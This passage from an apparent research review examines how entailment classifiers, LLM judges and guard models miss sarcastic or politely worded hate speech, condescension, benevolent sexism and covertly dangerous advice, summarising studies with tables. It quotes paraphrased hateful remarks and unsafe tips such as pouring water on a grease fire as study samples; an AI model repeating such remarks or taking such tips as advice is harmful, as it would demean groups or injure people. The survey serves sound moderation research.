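2. OpenAI's GPT-3 rewrote each sentence and made the emotion explicit, for example by saying that the arguing is "so annoying". Three experts checked the result.
3. Two crowd workers each changed the new sentence as little as possible to make it sarcastic. "So annoying" became "so pleasant". Experts checked these sentences too and edited a quarter of them.
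4. GPT-3 wrote an explanation for each pair, and experts corrected 21% of the explanations.

The original sentence is the premise in every pair. The plain rewrite is labelled as an entailment and the two sarcastic versions as contradictions. There are 1,339 entailments and 2,678 contradictions, so a classifier that always answered "contradiction" would be right about 67% of the time.

In FLUTE, the sarcastic text is the hypothesis instead of the premise, but the labels follow the same convention. In context, "It's so pleasant to have to hear my next door neighbors argue" means that the arguing is annoying, which fits the premise. The label, however, is based on the literal claim that hearing them argue is pleasant. So is the explanation, which describes that claim as "not really accurate" without mentioning that the speaker means the opposite.

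The researchers tested two versions of the 3-billion-parameter T5 model on 750 of the sarcasm pairs. One was trained on 366,603 SNLI pairs with explanations, and the other on 7,035 FLUTE pairs.

| | Trained on SNLI | Trained on FLUTE |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 60.6% | 91.6% |
| Correct label and a passable explanation | 15.7% | 86.2% |
| Correct label and a better explanation | 2.4% | 56.2% |

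The last two rows require the explanation to score at least 50 or 60 out of 100 on an automatic comparison with the reference explanation. Even when only the labels were graded, the SNLI model scored lower than always giving the same label would. Training on FLUTE clearly helped, but some of the gain may come from a new shortcut. Every situation is unpleasant and every sarcastic version sounds pleased about it, so a model could learn to label cheerful hypotheses as contradictions without using the premise.

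The training could even make a harm judge worse. It teaches the model that mock praise conflicts with a bad situation, which helps it notice sarcasm. But it also teaches the model to take the praise literally when choosing a label. *Understanding Figurative Meaning through Explainable Visual Entailment* (2024) extends the same convention to images, using sarcastic captions as the contradictions.

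Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025), in *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on the metaphor pairs from FLUTE, the 2021 benchmark and three other datasets, but not on irony or sarcasm. The best model, Qwen2.5-72B, averaged 92.1% across the five datasets, but 85.9% after a language model rewrote the metaphors in literal language. If metaphor were the main difficulty, the literal text should have been easier. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri attribute much of the models' success to features such as word overlap, which the rewriting reduced, although mistakes in the automatic rewriting could also have lowered the scores. High scores on figurative NLI should therefore be treated as cautiously for large models as for RoBERTa.

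### Can current language models recognise sarcasm?

Most recent work does not use NLI and instead prompts a language model to judge whether a text is sarcastic. On isolated posts, the gains over older classifiers have been modest. *SarcasmBench* (2024) reports that GPT-4, without examples, had an F1 of only 39.8 out of 100 on a successor to the iSarcasm data. In *RAM-SD* (2026), GPT-4o averaged 68.7% accuracy across four sarcasm datasets without examples, while RoBERTa-base, a far smaller model trained on each dataset in turn, averaged 70.8%.

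*RAM-SD* describes a system that retrieves similar examples and uses several GPT-4o agents to examine the text from different angles. It scored 77.7%, but took about 19 seconds per text. On lines from television shows, most of its errors were missed sarcasm, which the paper attributes to the lack of the actors' voices and faces.

The trained classifiers also depend heavily on the kind of sarcasm they learned from. In *Irony Detection, Reasoning and Understanding in Zero-shot Learning*, Yi, Xia and Long (2025) trained and tested BERT on two collections of English tweets. It scored 0.69 and 0.78 when the training and test data came from the same collection, but 0.51 and 0.45 when they came from different ones. The scores fell even though both collections came from Twitter, so a classifier trained on sarcastic tweets may well do poorly on a chatbot's replies.

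Language models recognise sarcasm much better when the text includes the situation. *Language models achieve human-level sarcasm detection* (Tamás, Lengyel and Ligeti-Nagy, 2025) uses 56 short stories, each in two versions that end with the same remark, sincere in one and sarcastic in the other. Sometimes the versions differ by only one earlier word, such as "slowly" in place of "quickly". OpenAI's o3 answered 93.3% of the questions about sarcasm correctly, compared with 91.5% for people and 84.8% for GPT-4. The human group was small and not made up of native English speakers, so o3's lead is weak evidence that it recognises sarcasm better than people do.

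This design comes close to the missing test of polite and hostile wording, but it changes the context and keeps the remark the same. It also shows the limit of judging a reply without its context, because a classifier that received only the final remark would give the same answer for both versions and be right about at most half of them.

GPT-4 also did better on open questions (89.3%) than on closed ones (84.8%), such as yes/no questions, and an entailment judge can only answer closed questions.

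When language models misread irony, some lean towards the literal meaning. *(RSA)^2* (2025) uses scenarios in which a model must choose among the intended meaning of an ironic remark, its literal meaning, a statement that shares words with the remark, and an unrelated statement. The models were biased towards the literal and word-sharing options. A method that explicitly models the speaker's rhetorical strategy partly corrected this bias.

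*Decision Biases and Intent-Irony Decoupling in Large Language Models* (Guo, Sun and Guan, 2026) found the opposite tendency in newer models. The study compared ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, with 300 people on 140 short Chinese texts, all variations on ten stories. In one story, an opera singer tells her partner, "Tonight we gave a superb performance", after a show that ranges from excellent to disastrous depending on the version.

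| | People | Language models (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Is the remark ironic? | 74.6% | 68.9% |
| What does the speaker really believe? | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| What does the speaker want the listener to think? | 73.2% | 83.6% |

The models were better than people at identifying what the speaker believed but worse at judging whether the remark was ironic, mainly because they labelled too many remarks ironic. The published statistics imply that Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised about 99% of the ironic remarks but also labelled 60 to 75% of the non-ironic ones ironic. For people, the corresponding figures are about 87% and 38%.

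In some of the false alarms, the models rated lies as ironic. In one variation, the singer makes the same claim to a director who may dismiss performers for mistakes. The models correctly identified that she wanted the director to believe her, but their irony ratings fell much less than people's did. They seem to classify any remark that conflicts with the facts as ironic.

For detecting harm, the speaker's belief matters more than whether the remark is ironic. If it is clear that a writer despises women drivers, an LLM judge does not also need to classify the remark as sarcasm. An operator would therefore probably do better to ask the judge what the writer thinks of the target. But these stories describe the situation in full, which a short post rarely does.

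The newer results show that language models can often recover what a sarcastic speaker means. The 2021 figures, including RoBERTa's 94.8%, did not show this. The newer results still provide little evidence about entailment classifiers, which are much smaller.

### Sarcastic hate speech

Metin and Keküllüoğlu collected 479 entries from Ekşi Sözlük, a large Turkish discussion site, about Greeks, Jews or Israelis, and immigrants or refugees. Three native speakers labelled each entry for hate and sarcasm, and their definition of sarcasm included mock politeness and mock approval. One hateful entry pretends to defend Syrian refugees on a beach by asking whether they shouldn't "enjoy the beach a little bit" after growing tired in the war.

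Metin and Keküllüoğlu trained the encoders BERTurk and XLM-RoBERTa on each of two existing Turkish hate-speech datasets, SU-HS and Mayda. They also gave GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B a definition of hate speech but no examples. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Plain hate caught | Sarcastic hate caught | False alarms, plain text | False alarms, sarcastic text |
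|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTurk, SU-HS | 79% | 37% | 15% | 14% |
| BERTurk, Mayda | 82% | 40% | 20% | 23% |
| XLM-RoBERTa, SU-HS | 68% | 29% | 9% | 9% |
| XLM-RoBERTa, Mayda | 66% | 32% | 14% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99% | 82% | 26% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 76% | 42% | 60% |

The encoders caught about half as much hate when it was sarcastic. All four versions missed 41 of the 94 sarcastic hateful entries, and the typical misses involved mock praise, apparent approval or implied threats. The language models still caught most of the sarcastic hate but also flagged more than half of the harmless sarcasm, often political comments and criticism.

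A judge that flagged every sarcastic entry would have an F1 of 0.64. GPT-4.1 scored 0.67 and Llama 0.62, so neither separated hateful sarcasm from harmless sarcasm much better than flagging everything would. Both models are now old, and a current one might do considerably better.

The sarcastic and plain entries are different posts, not two versions of the same post, so some of the difference could arise because the sarcastic entries express milder or less obvious hostility. The dataset is also small, and the researchers looked for discussions likely to contain hate.

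None of these models is an entailment judge. The encoders are the closest comparison, because they are similar in size and XLM-RoBERTa is also the basis of some multilingual NLI models. Unlike an ordinary entailment judge, they were trained on thousands of labelled examples of hate speech, and they still missed most of the sarcastic hate speech. An entailment judge that reacts mainly to hostile wording would probably miss much of it too. One that flags text as readily as bart-large-mnli did on HateCheck might catch more, but with more false alarms.

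Training a classifier on sarcasm before training it on hate speech is one possible way to help it recognise indirect hostility. *Transfer Learning via Lexical Relatedness* (Cabrera, Lei and Ortega, 2025) tested this with a BERT-based classifier. On the ETHOS comments, the sarcasm training raised the share of hate that the classifier caught by 9.7%. On posts whose hate was only implicit, it made the flags more precise but lowered the share caught by 7.4%.

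## Prejudice and insult in courteous wording

A sarcastic writer says something false, so a reader who knows the facts can notice the mismatch, but much polite prejudice gives no such clue. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026), which concerns the detection of implicit hate, includes the example of a remark that a woman who won a quick promotion must know how to communicate with male bosses. The wording is civil and, taken literally, praises her, but the reader is left to infer the accusation that she didn't earn the job.

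### Six kinds of implicit hate

In *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) collected tweets that US hate groups and their followers posted between 2015 and 2017. They removed any tweet that an existing detector classed as offensive or that contained a swear word or slur from a list. Crowd workers then sorted the rest into explicit hate, implicit hate and not hate. Trained research assistants divided the implicit tweets into six categories.

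The last column of the table shows how often the researchers' best classifier, a BERT model trained on this dataset, classified hateful test tweets as harmless.

| Category | Paraphrased example | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Incitement | Our movement is growing fast, and that rally was only the start | 36.3% |
| White grievance | Caring about black lives and not white ones sounds racist | 29.6% |
| Stereotypes and misinformation | A question that assumes a group is prone to crime | 23.3% |
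| Inferiority | It's no coincidence that the best places to live are mostly white | 12.3% |
| Irony | Horror! A company may have to hire Americans | 9.3% |
| Threats and intimidation | All non-white immigration should end | 5.5% |

The low miss rate for irony is surprising after the results on sarcastic hate speech in Turkish. But irony, inferiority and threats were rare in the original tweets, so ElSherief and colleagues added tweets selected by a BERT classifier and examples from two other datasets. They warn that such additions may be easier to classify, and these three categories have the lowest miss rates. Weighting each category by its share of the original tweets gives an overall miss rate of about 28%.

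A BERT model trained on thousands of examples of implicit hate had an F1 of 70.4, compared with 55.2 for Perspective, which had no such training.

ElSherief and colleagues also examined 100 of the tweets the model missed. In the largest group (25%), the harm depended on how the tweet framed a person or group, as in a headline that mentions the religion of three convicted men. In 19%, the harm came from linking two harmless statements, such as "I like him" and "he's white". Coded symbols and irony accounted for 15% each. In its false alarms, the model tended to flag tweets merely for containing words such as "Jew" or "Black".

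### The implied statement as a hypothesis

For each implicit tweet, two annotators named the group it targets and wrote out what it implies in a simple form, such as "immigrants are" followed by the accusation. *Leveraging World Knowledge in Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (Lin, 2022) quotes the tweet "this selfie is so white, i love it", with the implied statement "Minorities are less than whites".

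This is already an NLI pair, with the tweet as the premise and the implied statement as the hypothesis. The correct label is implied entailment, as in INLI. No published study appears to have tested an NLI model on these pairs. Many models would probably label this one neutral under the strict MNLI standard, because someone who likes a pale selfie doesn't definitely think less of minorities.

Such a test would need wrong pairs, because every implied statement in the dataset fits its tweet and a model that always answered "entailment" would get a perfect score. Swapping the statements between tweets would provide wrong pairs, but many would be easy to reject because the statement would name a different group. It would be better to use a harmless tweet about the same group as the premise.

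The implied statements could also help an operator who wants to use a specific hypothesis but can't anticipate the accusation. ElSherief and colleagues trained the language model GPT-2 to generate the implied statement from the tweet alone. For a tweet telling Mexicans that they couldn't build a country like the United States, it generated "mexican people do not build things", where an annotator had written "mexicans are incompetent". A judge could use one model to propose an accusation and an entailment model to check whether the text supports it. The check would be essential because GPT-2 was trained only on hateful tweets and would probably generate insults for harmless ones too.

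Existing tests of entailment judges provide some indirect evidence. The bart-large-mnli judge detected 89.3% of HateCheck's implicit derogation, but those short sentences name their target and often contain a crude image. Ghilene and colleagues tested NLI models on posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. ElSherief and colleagues put the proportion of profanity in the hateful posts there at 7.8%, compared with 69.8% for one of the Twitter datasets. The BART and RoBERTa models had macro-F1 scores of 62.0 and 62.6 on Stormfront, only about five points below the 66.9 of a BERT model trained on those posts. On posts from Gab, another social network, they were more than 20 points behind. So the NLI models don't seem to depend on swearing. But a post can be openly hostile without it, and a score of 62 is not high.

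Asking directly about implication didn't reliably help. When Ghilene and colleagues replaced "contains" with "implies" in the hypothesis, BART's average score rose by 12 points, but the other three models' averages fell, RoBERTa's by 12.5 points.

### Missing background knowledge

Some implicit hate can't be understood without outside facts. The incitement example in the table comes from a tweet that mentions Charlottesville, and a reader has to know that white supremacists held a rally there in 2017. Lin tried to supply such facts by finding the names in each tweet and adding the first two sentences of the matching Wikipedia article. This raised a classifier's F1 score for distinguishing hate from non-hate from 65% to 75%.

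The addition helped most when the article contained a telling term, such as "rally" or "Ku Klux Klan", so the classifier may have gained more hostile words to match rather than a better understanding of the tweet. On the harder task of choosing among the six categories, the addition lowered F1 from 52% to 41%, and F1 on irony from 33% to 20%. An operator could add background to an entailment judge's premise in the same way, but it would not help with the remark about the promotion, which mentions no name to look up.

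### Training on implied statements

Other researchers have used the implied statements to train ordinary hate-speech classifiers. These classifiers convert each text into a list of numbers, treated as a point in space, and use its position to classify the text as hateful or not. ImpCon, a method from 2022, moves each hateful post closer to its implied statement and farther from most other examples in the same training batch. Two politely worded posts with the same hidden message should therefore end up close together, even if they share few words.

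Muhamad and Sari (2026), in *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability*, argue that this pushes away too many similar posts. Their method, ImpSH, uses three texts at a time:

1. The starting point is a hateful post.
2. Its implied statement is the text that should be close to it.
3. The text that should be further away is a non-hateful post that the model could easily confuse with the hateful one.

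If $d_{+}$ is the distance from the post to its implied statement, $d_{-}$ the distance to the non-hateful post and $\alpha$ a chosen margin, the penalty is

$$L = \max(0,\; d_{+} - d_{-} + \alpha)$$

Suppose the distances are 0.30 and 0.45 and the margin is 0.20. The penalty is 0.05, because the non-hateful post is only 0.15 further away. Training adjusts the model to reduce this penalty along with the usual classification error.

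Muhamad and Sari trained two encoders, BERT and HateBERT (a version of BERT adapted to abusive language), on Latent Hatred. They tested both models on Latent Hatred, SBIC (posts annotated for social bias) and DynaHate (examples that people wrote to challenge a model). The scores are macro-F1, out of 100.

| Encoder | Test set | Ordinary training | ImpCon | SharedCon | ImpSH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
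| BERT | Latent Hatred | 77.7 | 78.0 | 78.4 | 78.3 |
| BERT | SBIC | 56.9 | 60.8 | 65.2 | 61.4 |
| BERT | DynaHate | 53.3 | 57.9 | 59.1 | 59.2 |
| HateBERT | Latent Hatred | 76.5 | 77.4 | 77.1 | 76.4 |
| HateBERT | SBIC | 58.8 | 63.9 | 63.5 | 65.0 |
| HateBERT | DynaHate | 54.8 | 59.5 | 57.7 | 60.8 |

ImpSH gained almost nothing over ordinary training on the dataset it was trained on, but it gained 4.5 to 6.2 points on the other two. Most of that gain came from the implied statements, since a version that used synonym-swapped copies of the post instead gained at most 2.3 points. But SharedCon, which groups posts with similar meanings and needs no implied statements, did about as well with BERT and was clearly better on SBIC. When Muhamad and Sari trained on SBIC instead, ImpSH gained 0.2 to 2.1 points on the other datasets.

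The best transfer score, 65.2, is far below the scores of around 78 on familiar data. Some of that drop may come from differences in how hate is defined across the datasets. The study doesn't report recall, so the share of hateful posts missed is unknown. The hateful posts in SBIC and DynaHate also include explicit ones. In one example of a familiar error, the model placed a post attacking immigrants close to one condemning slurs, apparently because they share vocabulary.

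### Toxic comments on news sites

The posts discussed so far come mostly from sources chosen for hateful content. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) studied ordinary reader comments from about 50 news sites, using a RoBERTa classifier trained on 20,000 of them. It labelled 94% of 4,000 test comments correctly, but only 316 of the 4,000 were toxic, so labelling every comment harmless would have been 92% accurate. The classifier missed 120 of the toxic comments (38%) and flagged 118 harmless ones.

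Dhara and Sheth describe the misses as indirect, rhetorical or dependent on context, but don't count each type. They also estimated how much each word contributed to a classification. When the classifier correctly flagged a comment, a few openly insulting words often accounted for most of the comment's score. In the missed comments, no word contributed much. We would expect this pattern from a model that relies on hostile vocabulary, but the researchers looked only at selected examples, not the full set of 120 misses.

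Larger models also have trouble with some implicit hate. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that GPT-4o often misreads hate expressed through metaphor. Wen and colleagues (2023) showed that language models can produce implicitly toxic text that existing detectors fail to flag.

### Condescension

Condescending writers often mean well. In *SemEval-2022 Task 4*, Perez-Almendros, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert (2022) describe a competition they organised to detect condescension in news paragraphs about vulnerable groups. One of their examples, "Refugees are wonderful people", is praise, but it treats a varied group as a single type. Other forms include presenting a small act of charity as life-changing, and speaking on a group's behalf as though its members couldn't speak for themselves.

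The best of the 77 teams had an F1 of 65.1. Its system caught 65.6% of the 317 condescending paragraphs and missed about 109. A plain RoBERTa baseline caught almost as many (65.3%) but raised far more false alarms. Published precision implies about 318 for the baseline and about 114 for the winning system.

None of the systems that Perez-Almendros and colleagues describe is based on entailment. The most similar one, from Deng, Dou and colleagues (2022) in *BEIKE NLP at SemEval-2022 Task 4*, came fourth with an F1 of 64.1. They put each paragraph into a sentence with a blank and trained a DeBERTa model to fill in the word for the right label. Like an entailment classifier, it uses a category expressed in ordinary language, but it was trained on 10,469 labelled paragraphs. Its F1 on individual types of condescension ranged from 65.6 for texts in which the writer poses as a saviour to 35.9 for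 euphemisms and poetic metaphors.

In *Identifying Condescending Language*, Perez-Almendros and Schockaert ask why ordinary classifiers did as well as they did on such a subtle task. They distinguish condescension in how something is said from condescension in what is said. Condescending style has recognisable habits, such as "we must" and "we have a responsibility". Other text is condescending because of the idea itself, as when a news report describes people ordering pizzas and donating the leftovers to homeless shelters.

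The researchers expected models to learn the style from any examples, but to recognise a condescending idea only after seeing similar ones. To test this, they removed all training paragraphs about one group and then tested the model on that group. F1 fell from 43.6 to 25.3 for migrants and immigrants and from 60.2 to 54.4 for homeless people, but rose from 31.5 to 41.7 for women. The results for single groups are rough, because the test set has only 29 condescending paragraphs about migrants and immigrants and 22 about women, and scores varied by several points between runs. Still, the fall for migrants is large. An off-the-shelf entailment model is in a similar position for every group, since SNLI and MNLI weren't designed to train models to recognise condescension.

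### Benevolent sexism

Psychologists divide sexism into hostile and benevolent forms. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) gives "Women are too easily offended" as an example of hostile sexism and "Women should be cherished and protected by men" as an example of benevolent sexism. The second sentence sounds kind but presents women as dependent. The paper also cites research in which benevolent sexism harmed women's performance on cognitive tasks more than hostile sexism did.

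*Automatic Detection of Sexist Statements Commonly Used at the Workplace* (2020) reports that Jha and Mamidi's 2017 study of tweets had an F1 of 0.80 for benevolent sexism and 0.61 for hostile sexism. However, *Divided by discipline?* (2024), a literature review, attributes to the same study the view that benevolent sexism is harder to detect. The benevolent tweets may have scored higher because they repeat stock phrases, which a classifier can learn easily. If so, a high score on them is weak evidence that a classifier can detect less formulaic remarks.

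Results for language models are mixed. In *Adaptable Moral Stances of Large Language Models on Sexist Content* (2024), two of eight older models, Falcon and WizardLM, labelled most implicitly sexist texts as not sexist. WizardLM correctly classified 29.0% of one set of 596 sexist texts, and Mistral 82.1%. *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* (2026) used Claude to look for both forms of sexism in parliamentary speeches. Human annotators agreed with 77 to 86% of Claude's flags, but Claude found only 43 to 46% of the speeches that they had flagged. The benevolent sexism was mostly in speeches that supported women's rights, so a judge that treated support for a group as a sign of harmlessness would miss most of it.

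The wording of the hypothesis matters when an entailment classifier is tested on courteous prejudice. The hypothesis "This text is hostile to women" is arguably false of a sentence about cherishing them, so a model could be right to reject it. "This text treats women as weaker than men" would be a fairer test.

### Do misses increase as harm becomes less direct?

Sorting sentences into "implicit" and "explicit" puts a faint hint and a thinly veiled insult in the same category. *ImpScore* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) presents a model that scores implicitness on a continuous scale, defining it as the gap between what a sentence literally means and what the speaker intends by it. The gap is almost zero for "You are talking too loudly" but large for "I'm finding it a bit hard to concentrate" if the speaker means the same thing.

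ImpScore measures the gap as follows:

1. An encoder converts the sentence into 768 numbers.
2. Two learned transformations reduce these to a set of 64 numbers for the literal meaning and another 64 for the intended meaning.
3. A third transformation converts the intended meaning into the same terms as the literal one, so that the two can be compared.
4. The score is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two sets. It runs from 0 to 2, and higher means more implicit.

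Wang and colleagues trained ImpScore on 56,290 pairs of an implicit sentence and an explicit one with a similar meaning. They took some pairs from implicit-hate datasets and others from NLI datasets, reasoning that an implicit sentence often entails its explicit version. ImpScore scored the implicit sentence higher in 95% of held-out pairs. In a small study, ten people ranked sets of four sentences by implicitness. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the intended order, ImpScore averaged 0.73 on one half of the sets and 0.80 on the other, while individual participants averaged between 0.53 and 1.

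The researchers then divided hateful texts from three datasets into eight bands of implicitness and gave them to GPT-4-Turbo, Llama-3.1-8B and OpenAI's moderation tool. On two of the datasets, all three systems detected less of the hate as implicitness rose, and very little in the highest bands. On the third, detection also declined, except that GPT-4-Turbo and Llama improved in the top band, where Wang and colleagues found that the texts were very similar to one another.

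This supports the idea that systems miss more harm as it becomes less direct, at least for the models of 2024. But the same datasets supplied training pairs for ImpScore, so the metric isn't fully independent of them. The experiment also included no harmless texts, so it can't show whether the systems became worse at distinguishing harmful texts from harmless ones. Wang and colleagues didn't test an entailment classifier.

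They also found that ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written hate that is supposed to be entirely implicit, had a low average score for implicitness. Language models, or at least the older one that wrote ToxiGen, may express prejudice less subtly than people do.

### When people disagree about the label

A classifier can only miss harm if the text is harmful, and people often disagree about whether implicitly hostile text is. In Latent Hatred, at least two of the three crowd workers chose the same label for 95.3% of the tweets, but all three agreed on only 45.6%. Research assistants later rejected about 15% of the tweets that the crowd had labelled implicit hate (756 of 4,909). After several training sessions, the assistants' chance-corrected agreement when assigning categories was 0.61 in one check and 0.55 in another. Crowd workers had agreed less than 30% of the time on the same task.

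The figures for condescension are similar. Two annotators agreed at a rate of 41%, or 61% without the paragraphs that either had marked as borderline.

So in some of the recorded misses, the classifier probably gave the same label as a reasonable minority of people. This may also explain part of the ImpScore result, if people disagree most about the most implicit texts. But disagreement is unlikely to explain everything, because the test set for the condescension task excluded paragraphs that both annotators had called borderline, and the best system still missed a third of the condescending paragraphs that remained.

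ElSherief and colleagues counted a tweet as hateful whether two or all three annotators voted that way, so their miss rates don't show whether the BERT model failed mainly on doubtful cases or also on clear ones. Reporting misses separately for texts on which every annotator agreed would help to settle this.

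## Dangerous advice in a neutral tone

Whether advice is dangerous is usually less open to interpretation than whether a remark is covertly prejudiced, but the wording may give no hint of the danger. Advice to take a warm bath for chest pain, for example, contains no sarcasm or contempt, so a reader needs to know something about heart attacks to recognise the harm.

*Mitigating Covertly Unsafe Text within Natural Language Systems* (Mei, Kabir and colleagues, 2022) sorts text that can lead to physical injury by how much reasoning it takes to see the danger. Overtly unsafe text contains a violent word, such as "punch" in an instruction to punch someone. Covertly unsafe text contains no such word but would injure someone who followed it. The paper's example is advice to pour water on a grease fire, which spreads the burning fat. Indirectly unsafe text, such as hate speech and bullying, contains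 no dangerous instruction but may lead to injury later.

They trace covertly unsafe text to three gaps in a system's knowledge, and each would also cause trouble for a judge:

- Limited information. Almond milk is a sensible substitute for milk unless the reader is allergic to nuts. A judge that receives only the reply can't know about the allergy.
- Incompatible information. Two remedies can be safe separately and dangerous together, so a judge that checks one sentence at a time would pass both.
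- Incorrect information. Some widely repeated first-aid advice is wrong. The chest-pain advice belongs here.

Neutrally worded advice can also cause harm that isn't physical. *MENTOR* (2025) describes similar risks in finance, education and management, where a reply can seem harmless but be harmful in context.

### SafeText

Levy, Allaway and colleagues (2022), in *SAFETEXT*, built a dataset of covertly unsafe advice and tested NLI models on it. They assembled it as follows:

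1. They collected about 17,000 posts from two Reddit forums that parody everyday tips, keeping only posts with a score of at least five from other users.
2. Five crowd workers judged each post. The researchers kept the 2,147 posts that at least four workers thought could cause physical harm.
3. Five workers then judged whether a child would have the common sense not to follow the advice. The researchers kept the 370 posts for which at least three said no. A looser threshold would have let in posts with words such as "stab" and "kill".
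4. The researchers split each post into a scenario and a piece of advice, which left 367 different scenarios.
5. Crowd workers wrote plausible, safe advice for the same scenarios, 1,095 pieces in all.

SafeText changes the content and keeps the tone fairly constant, which is nearly the reverse of the missing test of politeness. A judge that relies on hostile wording should therefore do badly on SafeText.

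The safe and unsafe advice aren't perfectly matched. The unsafe advice began as jokes and averages seven words, while the safe advice averages five, so a model could partly separate them by length or oddness. The jokes may also differ from the mistakes that chatbots make.

### How three NLI models labelled the advice

Levy and colleagues used the scenario as the premise and the advice as the hypothesis. They tested three versions of RoBERTa-large. One was trained on MNLI, one on SNLI, and one on both of these plus Adversarial NLI and FEVER, a fact-checking dataset.

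| Training data | Advice | Contradiction | Neutral | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Unsafe | 17.8% | 81.9% | 0.3% |
| MNLI | Safe | 5.9% | 93.0% | 1.1% |
| SNLI | Unsafe | 32.4% | 66.7% | 0.9% |
| SNLI | Safe | 7.1% | 90.6% | 2.3% |
| Mix with Adversarial NLI | Unsafe | 10.0% | 90.0% | 0.0% |
| Mix with Adversarial NLI | Safe | 2.2% | 97.2% | 0.6% |

The researchers also found that the unsafe advice had a higher entailment score than the safe advice in 40 scenarios with the mixed model and in 84 with the MNLI model.

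Levy and colleagues expected the models to label unsafe advice "contradiction", because nobody should follow it in the given scenario, and safe advice "entailment" or "neutral". They conclude from the many neutral labels that the models have no strong concept of commonsense safety.

The models labelled unsafe advice a contradiction at three to five times the rate of safe advice. Treating "contradiction" as a warning would still have caught few dangers, and about half of the MNLI model's warnings (65 of 131) would have been for safe advice, which is three times as common in the dataset.

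The mixed model produced the fewest contradictions for unsafe advice, although its training data includes Adversarial NLI, which gave the best recognition of implied entailments in the tests by Havaldar and colleagues. It also produced the fewest contradictions for safe advice. It gave safe advice a higher entailment score than unsafe advice in 89% of scenarios, compared with 83% for the SNLI model and 77% for the MNLI model. So it seems to separate the two kinds of advice at least as well as the other models, but to be less likely to assign any label except neutral.

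The training data may explain this. A model trained only on SNLI, where a contradiction is a false caption, may learn to reject any action that seems out of place. Adversarial NLI contains many examples written so that such guesses fail. But the training mix also includes FEVER, and Levy and colleagues didn't test the two datasets separately.

### Is "neutral" a mistake?

A premise might read "If you need to put out a grease fire", with an instruction as its hypothesis. The premise isn't a complete statement, and an instruction is neither true nor false. Even if the hypothesis were "You should throw water on it", a claim about what someone should do neither follows from the existence of a fire nor contradicts it. Neutral is therefore a defensible label for every pair in the dataset, safe or unsafe. But the researchers' standard would mark a model that always answered "neutral" as right about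 all the safe advice and wrong about all the unsafe advice.

The models may also have scored the advice as a prediction of what the person does next. Safe advice would then score higher because it describes what people usually do, and because the workers who wrote it had instructions to make it plausible. This would explain most of the difference in entailment scores even if the models could not detect danger at all.

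For these reasons, the share of unsafe advice labelled neutral doesn't measure how often the models missed harm. None of the three models had to decide whether the advice was harmful. A direct test would put the scenario and the advice together in the premise and use a hypothesis such as "Following this advice could injure someone". The right label would be entailment for the unsafe advice and neutral or contradiction for the safe advice. "Could injure someone" is better than "is harmful" because it describes a consequence and doesn't depend on a norm. Researchers would need to try several wordings and report results with and without the neutral score.

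A second version of the test could add the relevant fact to the premise. If a model doesn't flag the chest-pain advice at first, but does once the premise states that such pain can signal a heart attack, it was missing that knowledge. If it still doesn't flag the advice, it can't apply the knowledge even when the operator supplies it.

In 2022, Levy and colleagues asked only GPT-3 directly about harm. It recognised 75.9% of the unsafe advice and correctly passed 88.8% of the safe advice. GPT-3 was roughly 500 times the size of RoBERTa-large, but it also had a much more suitable question, so the result doesn't show that the bigger model is better.

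### Supplying the missing facts

If the difficulty is a lack of knowledge, looking up the facts should help. Mei, Levy and Wang (2022), in *Foveate, Attribute, and Rationalize*, tested this on SafeText with a system that works in three steps:

1. GPT-3 names the topic it needs to know about, such as the interaction between a drink and a metal container.
2. A search of Google or Wikipedia retrieves short passages on that topic.
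3. GPT-3 reads the passages, decides whether the advice is safe and gives a reason.

The system recognised between 90.5% and 95.9% of the unsafe advice, depending on the source and the number of passages, compared with the earlier 75.9%. However, it also used a newer version of GPT-3 with up to 16 worked examples, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the retrieved facts.

Comparisons within the new system are more informative because they keep the model the same. With three passages, limiting Google searches to .org, .edu and .gov sites raised accuracy on unsafe advice from 90.5% to 93.0%, a difference of only about nine items. Using five passages instead of three raised it further, to 95.9%, but accuracy on safe advice fell from 90.8% to 87.7%. Mei and colleagues suggest that the model becomes more cautious when any of the retrieved text mentions possible harm. If so, some of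 the improvement on unsafe advice comes from the model flagging more advice overall, rather than from better knowledge.

Retrieved facts would also let an operator use an entailment model for something closer to its original task. The premise could be "Chest pain that comes and goes can signal a heart attack and needs urgent care", and the hypothesis could be the chatbot's claim that such pain "is nothing to worry about". A model should label this pair a contradiction, which the operator could treat as a flag. The model wouldn't need medical knowledge, but the operator would need a reliable source and a way to find the right passage. The method also works only when the advice states a claim, so it would miss an instruction like "Take a warm bath", which doesn't contradict the premise.

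### Newer judges and their false alarms

Larger models soon improved on GPT-3's score. The figures in *ASSERT* (Mei, Levy and Wang, 2023) imply that GPT-4 misjudged only about 2.5% of SafeText's unsafe advice, but 19.8% when the question mentioned a plausible benefit of following it. Helpful replies usually explain the benefits of their advice, so the second figure may be more relevant to judging chatbot output.

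Smaller judges have a different weakness. In *When Words Are Safe But Actions Kill*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several of them on instructions that sound harmless but are physically dangerous. They used an adapted version of SafeText, two existing robot task sets (SafeAgentBench and EARBench), and a new set, PJB-2K. The Qwen2.5 judges are general language models that had to answer "SAFE" or "UNSAFE". The others are guard models, trained specifically to moderate text.

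| Test set | Judge | Hidden dangers caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeText | Qwen2.5-3B | 97.9% | 65.7% |
| EARBench | Qwen2.5-3B | 80.4% | 74.6% |
| SafeAgentBench | Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6% | 27.3% |
| SafeAgentBench | Qwen2.5-32B | 95.7% | 37.0% |
| SafeAgentBench | Llama Guard 3-1B | 0% | 0% |
| PJB-2K | Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6% | 71.2% |
| PJB-2K | Qwen2.5-72B | 93.5% | 78.6% |
| PJB-2K | Granite Guardian 3.0-2B | 91.1% | 84.3% |
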